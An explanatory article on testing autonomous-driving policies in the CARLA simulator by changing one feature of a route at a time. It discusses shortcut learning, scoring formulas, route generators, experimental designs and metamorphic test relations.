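# Testing how small changes in route and surroundings alter autonomous driving decisions

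## What is a route variant, and what does it test?

Route-variant testing is a way to examine the software that drives an automated car. A tester takes a route that the software already drives well, changes one thing about it (a sign, the number of lanes, its position on the map) and compares how the car drives before and after. Testers usually do this in simulation, where they can recreate the same street as often as they like and nobody gets hurt in a crash.

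At a simulated construction site, traffic cones and a large warning sign close one lane, and the car has to move into the next lane to get past. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested a neural network called PlanT 2.0 in this situation, and it scored a perfect 100. When they removed the cones but left the sign, its score fell to 0. The simulator gives PlanT 2.0 the exact positions of the objects around the car, so it cannot have failed to detect the sign. Another network, TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner (lidar), depended on the sign instead. It scored 33 with the site complete and 0 when the sign was removed.

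The *driving policy* is the software under test. It turns sensor data, or a description of the scene, into a planned path, a speed or a control command. The car it drives, the *ego vehicle*, follows a *route*, which consists of a start point, an end point and the lanes between them. The tester places a *scenario* on the route, meaning a scripted traffic situation such as the construction site or a pedestrian who steps out. A *route variant* is a copy of the unmodified route, or *base route*, with a known change to its location, road layout, signs, objects or scenery. A *decision flip* occurs when the car stops on either the base route or the variant but drives on through the other, or when it passes the test on only one of them.

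A route variant rarely matches the original route in everything except the intended change. In *BranchDrive*, Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) replayed simulated routes with the same map, scenario and random seed, but did not assume that the simulator's full internal state matched between runs.

### The systems under test

The traditional design is a modular stack, in which one module detects objects, another predicts where they will go, and another plans a path. Each passes a compact result to the next through a fixed interface. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) grant that such a stack is easy to interpret, but note that errors accumulate and information gets lost between modules. An end-to-end network turns raw sensor data into a path or a control command, and its developers optimise all the steps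 together. Some recent end-to-end networks build on language models. SimLingo, for instance, drives using a single front camera and can also describe the scene in words.

A privileged planner makes no perception errors, because the simulator gives it the true positions of objects. No real car could run one in that form, but it makes it easier to find out why a policy fails. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built the one in *PlanT 2.0* for this purpose. Moving a cone in a list of objects takes one edit, whereas moving it in a camera image and a lidar scan is laborious and may introduce other differences. They acknowledge that some findings from privileged inputs may not carry over to policies that use sensors, but they expect most to do so within the simulator, because they trace most of the failures to the training data rather than the form of the input.

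The 2026 Fail2Drive tests covered six end-to-end networks, PlanT 2.0 and a rule-based planner. They did not include a traditional modular stack, so the results provide little evidence about that design.

Most of the learned policies learn to drive by imitation. Developers record an expert driver, which in simulation is normally another program, and train the network to reproduce what the expert did in each recorded situation. Holtz and colleagues name two well-known weaknesses of this method, covariate shift and causal confusion. In covariate shift, the network's own small errors carry the car into situations the expert never encountered, where the recordings offer no guidance. In causal confusion, the network learns a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data without being the reason for it. Cones are a likely shortcut. If every closed lane in the recordings has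 cones beside it, a network can fit the data equally well by changing lanes in response to the cones or to the closure.

How the expert drives also matters. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, found that their expert slowed down for pedestrians while a parked vehicle still hid them from the camera. They changed it to brake later and harder, once the pedestrian was in plain view. The expert's collision rate with pedestrians stayed the same, but the networks that learned from it hit about a quarter as many pedestrians as before.

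### CARLA, its routes and its expert

Much of the research uses CARLA, an open driving simulator that produces camera images and lidar scans, runs the surrounding traffic and moves the car according to the policy's commands. Its maps are called towns. Town05 is a square grid with several lanes in each direction, and Town07 is a rural area with narrow roads and hardly any traffic lights. Testers can also place props from CARLA's catalogue, such as benches and bins, anywhere while the simulation runs. Town12 and Town13 are two of the largest maps. According to CARLA's *Town 13*, Town13 measures 10 by 10 km and shares many features with Town12 but has different buildings, road textures and vegetation, so that developers can train on one and test on the other to expose overfitting.

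The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition on these maps. Its version 2.0 supplies 90 training routes in Town12, averaging 8.67 km, and 20 validation routes in Town13, averaging 12.39 km. Each route has around 100 scenarios. Zimmerlin and colleagues count 38 types of scenario, including merging onto a highway, turning left across oncoming traffic and yielding to an emergency vehicle. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* lists only three kinds of obstacle that block the lane and force a lane change: a construction site, an accident and a parked vehicle. A model therefore has few kinds of obstacle to learn from, and the 2025 PlanT 2.0 study attributes much of what it found to this lack of variety.

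The usual expert is PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner with privileged information. *PDM-Lite Dataset for CARLA Leaderboard 2.0* describes it as the first system to get through all the scenarios. Zimmerlin and colleagues explain how it works:

1. It computes a dense path to the destination. Where a scenario requires the car to leave its lane, it shifts a short stretch of that path sideways into the adjacent lane.
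2. It forecasts other road users two seconds ahead, on the assumption that they keep their current controls.
3. It picks the road user to follow and proposes a speed from a standard car-following formula.
4. It simulates where that speed would take the ego vehicle.
5. If the simulated ego vehicle overlaps with another vehicle, it drops the proposal and sets the target speed to zero.
6. It converts the path and the speed into steering, throttle and brake.

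The expert moves over because its rules already provide for the scenario, not because it detects from the road's appearance that the lane is closed. It does so in much the same way each time, so a network that copies it gets many examples of the manoeuvre but very little indication of which feature of the scene made it necessary.

Leaderboard routes are so long that a policy usually makes several mistakes on each, which makes it hard to tell which situation caused the trouble. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the task into 220 routes of about 150 m, each with a single scenario. Each of the 44 scenarios has five routes that differ in town and weather. PDM-Lite has a driving score of 97.02 on Bench2Drive and successfully completes 92.27% of the routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues call Bench2Drive a "training" benchmark because the policies have seen the test towns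 in training.

### Scoring a drive

An open-loop test compares the policy's output with a reference, usually the expert's path, without using that output to drive the car. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the car, so each action affects the policy's next input and a small error can grow.

Open-loop error can be a poor guide to closed-loop success. Jia and colleagues found that a network called UniAD-Base predicted positions that were on average 0.73 m from the recorded ones, yet completed only 9.5% of the closed-loop routes. A version of another network, TCP, was off by 1.70 m but completed 26.8%. Holtz and colleagues found a similar mismatch within one design. When they compressed the grid of features that perception passes to the planner, the closed-loop success rate rose from 36% to 57%, while the open-loop error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 m. They suspect that the uncompressed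 network had tied its actions to memorised landmarks. Such a shortcut hardly affects an average error over thousands of ordinary moments, but it can cause serious failures in the few situations where the landmark is misleading.

Open-loop tests are still useful for route variants because a tester can edit a single moment and check the planned path. PlanT 2.0 (2025) first found the dependence on cones this way, and closed-loop runs in Fail2Drive confirmed it.

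For closed-loop tests, CARLA's main measure is the *driving score*, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object and 0.70 for running a red light. A policy that completes 90% of a route and runs two red lights scores 90 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 44.1.

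Entrants in the competition discovered that this formula rewarded giving up. Each new infraction removes a share of everything earned so far, so on a long route it could pay to end the run early. In March 2025 CARLA changed the penalty for that reason and left the routes and scenarios as they were. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is 1 / (1 + the sum of the infractions' coefficients), with a coefficient of 0.40 for a red light and 0.70 for hitting a vehicle. The same drive can therefore have two scores:

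| Drive | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% completed, no infraction | 90 | 90 |
| 90% completed, one red light | 63 | 64.3 |
| 90% completed, two red lights | 44.1 | 50 |
| 100% completed, one vehicle hit | 60 | 58.8 |
| 40% completed, then a permanent stop | 40 | 40 |

Anyone who compares driving scores across papers has to check which version they use. Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive follow the older, multiplied form.

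The *success rate* is the share of routes that the ego vehicle completes without a disqualifying infraction. A policy that scores 100, 100, 60 and 40 on four routes has a driving score of 75, the mean, and a success rate of 50%. Jia and colleagues define success as reaching the destination in time with no violations, but published figures imply a slightly looser rule. In Fail2Drive, TCP has a success rate of 39.1% on the base routes but a driving score of 24.7. If every successful route had scored 100, the driving score would be at least 39.1.

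### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Whether a decision flip is a fault depends on the variant. Some variants don't change the right decision. For example, Gerstenecker and colleagues place a construction cone in an adjacent lane or a crowd of pedestrians on the sidewalk, and the car should drive on as before. Other variants require a new decision. When trucks or hay bales block the whole road, a policy that kept its lane on the base route has to stop and wait.

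A policy can be too sensitive to a change, so that it brakes needlessly or swerves into a lane where other cars are driving, or not sensitive enough, so that it drives into whatever has changed. PlanT 2.0 has both faults. It made a wide evasive manoeuvre around a single mailbox on the centreline that was not in its way, and its combined score (the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate) fell by 69.5% on fully blocked roads. A policy can have both faults if it has learned to react to a familiar arrangement of objects. It will then react when a similar arrangement appears in the wrong place, and fail to react when an unfamiliar object is in the way.

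Removing the cones from the construction site should not have changed the car's decision, because the lane was still closed and the car still needed to move over. PlanT 2.0 was too sensitive to the cones. This error is easy to misclassify as a lack of sensitivity because the car did too little. "The decision should stay the same" often means that the car should keep braking or swerving exactly as it did before.

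A single average over a fixed set of routes cannot reveal either fault. PlanT 2.0 has a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive, higher than any of the end-to-end networks in the Fail2Drive comparison. But if the cones and the closed lane always appear together, a policy that responds to the cones scores the same as one that responds to the lane. SimLingo and TransFuser++ have nearly equal combined scores on Fail2Drive's base routes, 80.9 and 80.8, but on the variants SimLingo drops to 62.2 and TransFuser++ to 67.5.

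Averaging over the variants as well solves only part of the problem, because it mixes variants that require no reaction with variants that require unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a closed road. For the four strongest learned policies in Fail2Drive, the first kind changed the combined score by between +4.1% and −13.7%, while the second kind cut it by 53.6% on average. A policy that rarely reacts to anything new would do well on the first kind and terribly on the second, and its overall mean would look mediocre for no visible reason.

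The driving score can also rank a wrong decision above a correct one. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) parked two cars on opposite sides of a road and narrowed the gap between them in 12 steps, from 3.64 m to zero. They classed the four narrowest gaps as blocked and ran each policy three times at every width. In its 12 runs at the blocked gaps, SimLingo never stopped, hit the parked cars every time and averaged 52.2 points. TransFuser++ stopped correctly in all 12 and averaged 40.6. The last two rows of the table above show how this can happen, since a collision removes a fixed fraction of the score, while a policy that correctly stops gets no credit for the rest of the route. Forcing a way through does not always score higher than stopping. Another policy, BridgeDrive, also made contact in all 12 runs and averaged 36.1. But over all 12 widths, the rule-based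 expert, which stopped at every blocked gap, came last of the seven policies.

Bulat and colleagues propose decision accuracy, a measure that averages how often the policy gets through cleanly where it should go and how often it stops where it should stop. A policy that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. Across their driving tests, the expert scores highest at 0.74, and the best learned policy, TFv6, scores 0.60.

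## How are route variants generated?

The 200 routes of Fail2Drive are hand-built pairs. Testers who need thousands of routes use a program to choose them. The program has to find places on a map where a scenario makes sense, and the tester has to decide which of the many possible changes are worth simulating. Several published generators were designed for training data, so they produce varied routes rather than pairs that differ in a single respect. Testers can reuse them, but have to hold constant some of the settings that the generators randomize.

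### Maps as lane graphs

CARLA's maps use OpenDRIVE, a standard file format for road networks. According to *Bridging Simulation and Usability* (Abouelazm, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025), an OpenDRIVE file describes each road's shape to the centimetre, including curvature and elevation, and records how lanes connect and where the traffic lights are. The paper uses this information to build a *lane graph*, a network of nodes joined by edges. Each node is a point on a lane where the simulator can place a vehicle, and edges lead from it to the next point ahead and to the lanes on its left and right. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) instead treats each lane as one node, with edges to the lane that continues it, to neighbouring lanes in the same direction and to lanes in the opposite direction.

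A route is a path through this graph. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a simple way to find turns. From each point where a car can start in CARLA, the program moves forward in 2 m steps until the lane branches, up to a limit of 40 steps. It then compares the heading 16 m along each branch with the heading at the fork. A difference of more than 25 degrees counts as a left or right turn, and anything less counts as straight on. The program then shifts the car's starting position and angle slightly at random and lets CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds. The autopilot picks its direction at random, so the program checks which manoeuvre the car made. It keeps the recording only if that manoeuvre was one of those available there and its quota is not yet full.

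Kieto balanced the recordings by manoeuvre, but 89% of the training examples showed straight driving because the car spends most of each 30-second recording approaching and leaving the junction. Averaging a policy's behaviour over a whole route similarly dilutes a tester's results with straight driving.

### Starting from the scenario

Holtz and colleagues wrote a more elaborate generator to train their driving network, BevAD. The usual training routes for CARLA contain some types of scenario 40 times and one type only six times, always in the same places. Their program starts from the scenario and looks for everywhere it could happen:

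1. It assigns the scenario to one of three classes of location: intersection, no intersection, or highway ramp.
2. It lists every point of that class on all of CARLA's maps as a possible trigger point, the spot where the scenario begins.
3. It filters the list by the needs of the scenario. At intersections it looks at traffic lights, stop signs, turning options, bike lanes and pedestrian crossings. Elsewhere it counts the adjacent lanes in each direction and checks for a parking lane or a shoulder. It divides ramps into on-ramps and off-ramps.
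4. It searches the lane graph in both directions from the trigger point to find a start and an end, without passing through another intersection. It draws the distances at random from a range that depends on the scenario.
5. It sets up CARLA's ready-made scenario at the trigger point and draws further settings at random, such as the spacing between cars in a stream of traffic.

For a left turn at a signalled junction, the filter keeps only junctions with traffic lights and a left exit from the ego vehicle's lane. An accident scene needs a shoulder on the right for the stopped vehicles and a lane on the left with traffic in the same direction. A scenario in which a parked car's door opens into a two-way street needs a parking lane on the right and an oncoming lane on the left.

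The random distances in step 4 keep a network from learning shortcuts such as braking a fixed distance after the start.

Holtz and colleagues put the output at more than a million unique combinations of route and scenario in their main text, but at more than 100,000 in their supplement, and do not explain the difference. They used 8,000 routes, far fewer than either figure, and these helped raise BevAD's success rate on Bench2Drive from 55.3% to 72.7%.

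Two routes from this generator usually differ in their junction, surroundings, approach length and traffic spacing all at once. This variety is good for training, but if a policy passes one route and fails the other, a tester can't tell which difference was responsible. The order of the generator's steps makes it easy to vary one thing at a time instead. To test the effect of location, a tester can draw the distances and settings once, then change only the trigger point. To test whether the policy relies on distance as a shortcut, the tester can keep the trigger point and move only the start.

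### Starting from the route

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) generated routes and scenarios with a script that uses rejection sampling, proposing them at random and discarding those that fail a test. They were training a privileged planner by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards through trial and error, and needed 300 million samples from CARLA. CARLA had too few hand-labelled scenarios for this, and repeating them would probably have led to overfitting.

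The script picks a random point on the map and extends the route metre by metre. At intersections it chooses a direction at random, and elsewhere it changes lane with a probability of 10%. Once the route is 1 km long, the script discards it if it is invalid, for instance because the car cannot appear at the starting point. Otherwise, it tries to place a scenario of a random type about every 100 m, so a finished route has up to ten scenarios. It draws each scenario's settings according to how often they occur in CARLA's hand-made scenarios, then tries to set the scenario up with CARLA's own code. If that fails, it tries other types until one works or it runs out of types.

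Jaeger and colleagues admit that some faulty routes and scenarios pass the tests. The mix is also uneven, because a scenario that fits almost anywhere is kept more often than one that needs a special layout. Holtz and colleagues avoid this imbalance by first fixing how often each scenario appears, then looking for a place to put it. Their routes also suit testing better because, like Bench2Drive's, each has only one scenario. On a 1 km route with ten scenarios, a delay at the second can change the traffic the car meets at the third.

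CaRL also reports that loading a new route in the standard CARLA Leaderboard software can take up to a minute, because the program reloads the town, computes the route and creates all the vehicles. Jaeger and colleagues shortened this by keeping each copy of the simulator in one town and computing all the routes in advance. CARLA also crashes occasionally, particularly on automatically generated scenarios. With more than 100 copies running in parallel, the crashes roughly doubled the training time.

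### Building new roads

Both generators can only use roads already on the map. Testers can also alter a map, by bending its roads with a formula or replacing its buildings, or build a new one. *ROADGEN* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) assembles road networks from eight types of component: straight road, curve, lane switch (where the number of lanes changes), fork, T-intersection, four-way intersection, U-shaped road and roundabout. Each type has versions with different lane markings and one to six lanes, for a total of 242 templates. The program fills in the length, lane width, position and direction.

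RoadGen starts with the template it has used least. It then extends an open end of the road with a template that fits, so that a two-way road with one kind of centre line continues as a road of the same kind. It again tries the least-used template first, and it rejects any component that would overlap with the road built so far. It chooses at random which open ends to extend, which gives the networks different shapes. It stops when it reaches a set number of components or has no open ends left.

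Finally, the program deletes duplicate networks. It treats two networks as duplicates if both contain the same kinds of connection between components. A straight road joined to a curve is therefore a duplicate of a longer chain in which straight roads and curves alternate.

Yang and colleagues compared RoadGen with joining templates at random, running each method for 24 hours at each of five network sizes. RoadGen produced between 400 and 580 distinct networks per size, on average only 3.9% more than the random method. Its larger advantage was speed in covering the templates. It took 1.24 hours on average to use all 242, while the random method took 7.75 hours. In a sample of RoadGen's networks, 92% to 96% compiled into usable 3D scenes, and the rest failed because of U-shaped roads that bent too sharply.

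RoadGen's deletion step can remove useful route variants. It compares component types and ignores lane counts, so it would delete one of two networks that have the same layout but different numbers of lanes, a pair that a tester might want. Changing the number of lanes in one place is also awkward because each joint has to match. A two-lane road widened to three lanes needs either wider neighbours or a lane switch at each end. RoadGen's networks also have no traffic signs or roadside objects. If a policy trained in CARLA's towns, which have these features, failed on a RoadGen network, the cause could be the shape of the road or the bare surroundings.

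### Choosing which variants to run

A generator can produce more variants than anyone can run. The review *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) distinguishes three levels of scenario description. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "the car turns left across oncoming traffic". A logical scenario adds parameters, such as the gap between oncoming cars, and a concrete scenario gives every parameter a value. A sampling design is the rule for picking concrete scenarios from a logical one.

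Random sampling is the simplest way to generate route variants. *Reason–Imagine–Act* (2026) gives each test drive a random start and destination in a random CARLA town, with 30 other vehicles and eight pedestrians. Each method is tested on 1,000 drives sampled this way. This gives a fair estimate of how the methods perform on typical routes, but it does not explain individual failures, since any two drives differ in nearly everything. Unusual layouts also appear only by chance.

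Changing one factor at a time shows much more clearly what causes a change in driving decisions. Bulat and colleagues did this for a signalled left turn in CARLA's Town03. In one series they changed the speed of the oncoming cars and kept their spacing fixed, and in another they changed the spacing and kept the speed fixed. Each series had 11 variants with three runs each, for a total of 33 runs per policy. This design misses effects that appear only when factors are combined. For example, a policy may cope with rain or a narrow lane alone but fail when it meets both.

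A full grid runs every combination of the chosen levels, so the number of runs multiplies with each new factor. The tester also has to choose the step size between levels, because finer steps require more runs and coarser steps can miss failures that occur between the tested values.

Combinatorial testing uses a set of variants in which every pair (or every triple) of levels occurs at least once, so the tester doesn't have to run every full combination. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a common two-stage version, in which combinatorial testing selects an interval for each parameter and random sampling then picks a number within it. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, testers mostly measure coverage of single factors or of interactions between two or three.

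Coverage of a single factor is the share of its levels that the tests include, and it can be much higher than coverage of pairs. Suppose a tester has six junctions and four roadside objects and runs five variants, which include five of the junctions and three of the objects. Coverage is 83% for junctions and 75% for objects, but the tests include only five of the 24 possible pairs, or 21%. *WM-Cov* (2026) combines both counts in a weighted sum, on the grounds that driving failures often come from an interaction between context and behaviour.

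The last option is to search for failures. The program runs a variant, measures how close the policy came to failing, and uses the result to choose the next variant. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that practitioners often combine scripted scenarios with such a search. A search can find rare failures in far fewer runs than a grid. But because it targets failures, the share of failures among its runs does not show how often the policy fails in general. The search also chooses different variants for each policy, so the results of two policies are hard to compare.

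A search can also create situations that no car could handle. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a false rejection. Examples include tests in which another car suddenly blocks the road, with no check on whether the ego vehicle could brake in time.

Some searches also assume that a policy that passes a hard test will pass all easier ones. Under that assumption, a tester could find the narrowest gap a car will drive through by repeatedly halving the range of possible widths. For gaps between zero and 3.64 m, nine tests would locate the limit to within a centimetre. Li and colleagues tested eight open-source driving systems for this consistency and for reproducible behaviour, and most fell short.

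In one example, Bulat and colleagues moved a vending machine and two bins progressively further into the road. TFv6 did not pass in 20 of 36 runs, including some of the easiest variants, where nothing stuck out into the lane. It passed cleanly every time only in the variant with the deepest obstruction. A halving search would therefore have returned a limit that did not exist. Their own program uses halving only to find where the geometry stops being feasible, which requires no driving. They then run each policy at every step.

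### A left turn with five factors

Suppose a tester wants to know what affects a policy's left turn at a signalled junction and picks these factors:

| Factor | All levels | Levels in the small design |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | six similar junctions | junctions 1 and 2 |
| Distance from start to junction | 30, 50, 70, 90 m | 30 and 90 m |
| Usable gap in oncoming traffic | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 s | 4 and 8 s |
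| Object on the corner | none, bench, bin, mailbox | none and bench |
| Weather | clear, overcast, rain | clear and rain |

Bulat and colleagues measured that the car needs about two seconds to cross their junction from a standstill, and they added a half-second margin. If the six junctions are about as wide, every gap in the table is long enough, so the right decision in every variant is to wait for a gap and complete the turn.

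The full grid has 6 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,440 variants, or 4,320 runs per policy at three runs each. If loading a route takes a minute, loading alone takes 72 hours.

For a smaller design, the tester keeps two levels of each of the five factors, which gives 2⁵ = 32 variants. A correctly chosen half of these is enough. To choose it, the tester labels one level of each factor −1 and the other +1, lists all 16 combinations of the first four factors, and sets the weather in each to the product of their labels. For junction 2 (+1), 30 m (−1), an 8-second gap (+1) and no object (−1), the product is +1, so this variant has rain.

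In the resulting 16 variants, each level appears eight times, and each pair of levels from two different factors appears four times. To measure the effect of the bench, the tester compares the eight variants that have a bench with the eight that don't. The levels of every other factor are evenly split between the two groups, so the effects of those factors cancel out. The tester can also separate the joint effect of any two factors from that of any other two, but not from the joint effect of the remaining three. Testers normally assume that three-way effects are small.

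Now suppose the policy has a hidden fault and fails whenever there is a bench at junction 2. The designs would deal with it as follows:

| Design | Variants | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 1,440 | 4,320 | finds the fault and its cause |
| One factor at a time, from junction 1 with no object | 18 | 54 | misses the fault |
| Every pair of levels at least once | at least 30 | at least 90 | meets the fault, but the cause may be unclear |
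| Random choice from the full grid | 16 | 48 | misses the fault about half the time |
| Half of the two-level grid | 16 | 48 | finds the fault and its cause |

The one-at-a-time design includes junction 1 with a bench, then junction 2 without one, and the policy passes both. In the 16-variant design, the policy fails all 12 runs with the bench at junction 2 and none of the other 36.

The small design succeeds here partly because the tester happened to include the bench. If the mailbox had been the problem, only the designs with all four objects could have found it. Testing two levels also cannot show where between 4 and 8 seconds a policy changes its behaviour. It is sensible to start with the small design and then run a finer series on the factors that affect the policy's behaviour.

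Even well-matched junctions differ in their buildings, markings, kerbs and slopes, so a difference in results between junctions 1 and 2 is evidence only about those two places. To draw conclusions about location in general, the tester has to repeat the design at other junctions. Using all six junctions in three pairs would take 48 variants and 144 runs, only a thirtieth of the full grid.

### Checking that a variant is valid

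A policy can fail a variant because the variant is broken, so testers should check the route first. The car has to fit at the starting point, and the path has to follow connected lanes in the legal direction, without lane changes across a solid line. Even a legal route can cause trouble on roads with several lanes, because CARLA's route planner decides in advance where the car should change lanes. Jaeger and colleagues saw an earlier policy, Roach, frequently collide with other cars when it changed lanes at these places. If a tester moves such a route slightly down the road, the forced lane change may coincide with a passing car, and the outcome may flip for a reason unrelated to the location.

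Objects need a check inside the simulator, because one that passes the earlier checks may still move once physics is simulated. Bulat and colleagues place each object, let it settle, and reject it if it has moved more than 10 mm. One series started with 23 roadside objects. Two failed the checks made before simulation, and another seven passed those but then tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road, which left 14. Even so, a vending machine in another series fell over in every run of one variant, and they excluded that variant afterwards.

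Traffic is harder to check in advance because it reacts to the car under test. A script may send an oncoming car towards a junction at a fixed time, but if the policy approaches slowly, that car has gone before the test car arrives, and the policy passes without facing the encounter. Rong and colleagues therefore check whether the intended encounter happened before they judge the policy. They also built an orchestrator, a program that changes the speeds and routes of the other cars during the run to bring the encounter about. In left-turn tests with two rule-based drivers, a scripted method produced the encounter in one out of three trials on average, and the orchestrator produced it in all three. The drawback for route variants is that the other cars may now behave differently on the base route and on the variant, so the tester keeps the encounter constant but not the traffic.

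Bulat and colleagues let the traffic run without intervening and measure the actual gaps between cars afterwards. These measurements showed that the oncoming cars in their tightest variant, spaced 0.45 seconds apart, crashed into each other before the ego vehicle arrived.

A variant can also be too easy. Li and colleagues describe a test in which the light is green and the car can drive through without changing speed. A careful policy and one that ignores traffic lights would both pass this test.

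The usual way to check whether a variant can be solved is to let an expert drive it, as Fail2Drive does. If the expert succeeds, a safe path exists. That does not prove that a policy with a camera could have found the path, because the expert, PDM-Lite, has privileged information. According to Jaeger and colleagues, this even includes the type and settings of the upcoming scenario.

A variant may be solvable even if the expert fails it. When Bulat and colleagues put a vending machine at the edge of a lane, they left at least 2.32 m of free width for a car 1.84 m wide. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, so an expert check would have marked the whole series as impossible. Yet the learned policy HiP-AD got through cleanly in 20 of its 36 runs.

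A gap therefore counts as passable if it measures at least 2.30 m across, which allows for the car's body, its mirrors and a safety margin on each side. This rule does not depend on any driver's skill, but the size of the margin is still a choice. One version of PlanT 2.0 drove through a 2.07 m gap three times without touching anything, although the rule classed the gap as blocked.

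## How can a tester tell that a changed decision is wrong?

Some failures on a route variant are easy to recognise because the simulator records them, such as hitting a cone or running a red light. It is harder to judge a car that arrives safely but takes another lane, waits longer or drives more slowly than on the base route, because nobody has specified the correct behaviour for the new route, and there may be more than one. Software testers call this the *oracle problem*, where an oracle is whatever decides if a test has passed. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still lists it as a major bottleneck in validating driving systems.

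Testers can't always rely on experts to judge whether a changed decision is wrong. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* that experts sometimes disagree about the correct manoeuvre in an unfamiliar situation. Checking only for collisions doesn't help either, because it favours timid driving. Li and colleagues point out that a system that always yields at an empty intersection can pass every safety test.

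### Comparing two answers

A tester who doesn't know the right answer can still check whether two answers fit together. Suppose a program computes sines and the tester has no table of correct values. The tester can run it on x and on x + 2π, which have the same sine. If the results differ, at least one is wrong. A rule of this kind is a *metamorphic relation*. It has the form

R = ir(x₁, x₂) → or(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

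where *ir* states how the two inputs differ and *or* states how the outputs should then compare. For a driving policy, x₁ is the base route, x₂ is the variant, and f gives what the car does on each. A broken relation does not show which drive was wrong, so the fault may lie in the base route.

Some relations require the output to stay the same. For example, thicker fog should not change the steering angle. Others require the output to change in a stated direction, such as the car slowing down when a pedestrian is at the roadside. A tester needs both types, because the first detects needless reactions and the second detects missing ones.

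Demanding exactly the same output is impractical. Slight drift in the detections would cause many false alarms, according to *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which tests perception systems that combine sensor data from several cars. Testers therefore set a tolerance. An earlier paper from the same group, *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024), applied 13 relations from the literature to InterFuser, an end-to-end policy, in CARLA. If a relation required slowing down, the speed had to fall by at least 20%, and if it required the same steering, the angle had to stay within one degree.

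They also had to line up the two drives, because a car that slows for a pedestrian reaches every later point at a different time. Their program uses dynamic time warping, which matches moments with similar values while keeping them in order. It then averages the violation over only the matches from the period when the relation should apply, such as when the pedestrian is close. If the car drives at 10 m/s on the base route, it should drive at no more than 8 m/s with the pedestrian present, so driving at 9 m/s is a violation of 1 m/s.

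Three safety experts rated the 50 most severe violations. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that a case posed a safety risk ranged from 4.12 to 4.52. But they saw diagrams marking where each violation occurred, and their ratings provide little evidence about milder ones.

At least one of the 13 relations is doubtful. It requires the steering to stay the same when the obstacle the car is avoiding changes size, but a wider obstacle may need a wider swerve. Yousefizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong or overly strict relation can produce false alarms, and they adjusted their thresholds in a pilot experiment.

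### Relations from traffic rules

Traffic law is an obvious source of relations. In *AUTOMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) selected 38 rules from German rulebooks and 72 from Californian ones, and had language models turn each into a relation. Every relation has the form *given* a type of road, *when* the tester adds or replaces something, *then* the car should respond in a certain way. For example, given an intersection, when the tester adds a red light, then the car should slow down. Several models each drafted their own version of a relation. ChatGPT-4o then checked whether the traffic rule supported each draft and whether its parts were consistent, and the program kept the draft with the best score.

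Three specialists in metamorphic testing rated whether the relations matched the written rules. They agreed or strongly agreed in 93.3% of their ratings for Germany and 94.4% for California. The ratings don't measure whether a violation means bad driving. Liang and colleagues examined that question with 15 licensed drivers.

For this test they edited real driving recordings, for instance by adding a pedestrian or snow, and let six driving networks predict a speed and a steering angle for each version. These were open-loop tests. The drivers watched 118 pairs of original and edited videos and judged whether the predicted motion was reasonable:

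| | Drivers thought it unreasonable | Drivers thought it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Relation broken | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

Liang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 14.8% of all cases. The relations flagged 44.1% of cases, so about a third of the flags were false by the drivers' judgment. The relations also missed 39% of the motions that the drivers found unreasonable. Some of the mismatch may arise because the drivers agreed with one another only modestly.

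In one false alarm, a network kept its speed after the editing program added snow, and the drivers thought that speed was still safe enough. In one missed case, a network slowed for an added red light, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop.

### How a bad relation raises false alarms

One German rule forbids driving faster than the limit on a sign. The language models turned it into a relation under which the car should slow down when the tester adds a 50 km/h sign. One specialist strongly disagreed, since a car already driving below 50 has no reason to slow down. The relation gets worse if the tester also requires a drop of at least 20%, as in the InterFuser tests:

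| Speed without the sign | Speed with the sign | Obeys the sign? | Result under the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 40 km/h | yes | false alarm |
| 60 km/h | 50 km/h | yes | false alarm |
| 80 km/h | 60 km/h | no | missed violation |
| 80 km/h | 50 km/h | yes | correct pass |

Liang and colleagues reply that their program selects only recordings in which the car is above the limit. That removes the error in the first row but not those in the second or third. A better rule is that the car must drive at no more than 50 km/h once it passes the sign. The tester can check this without a comparison with the base route, and should use such a rule directly where one exists.

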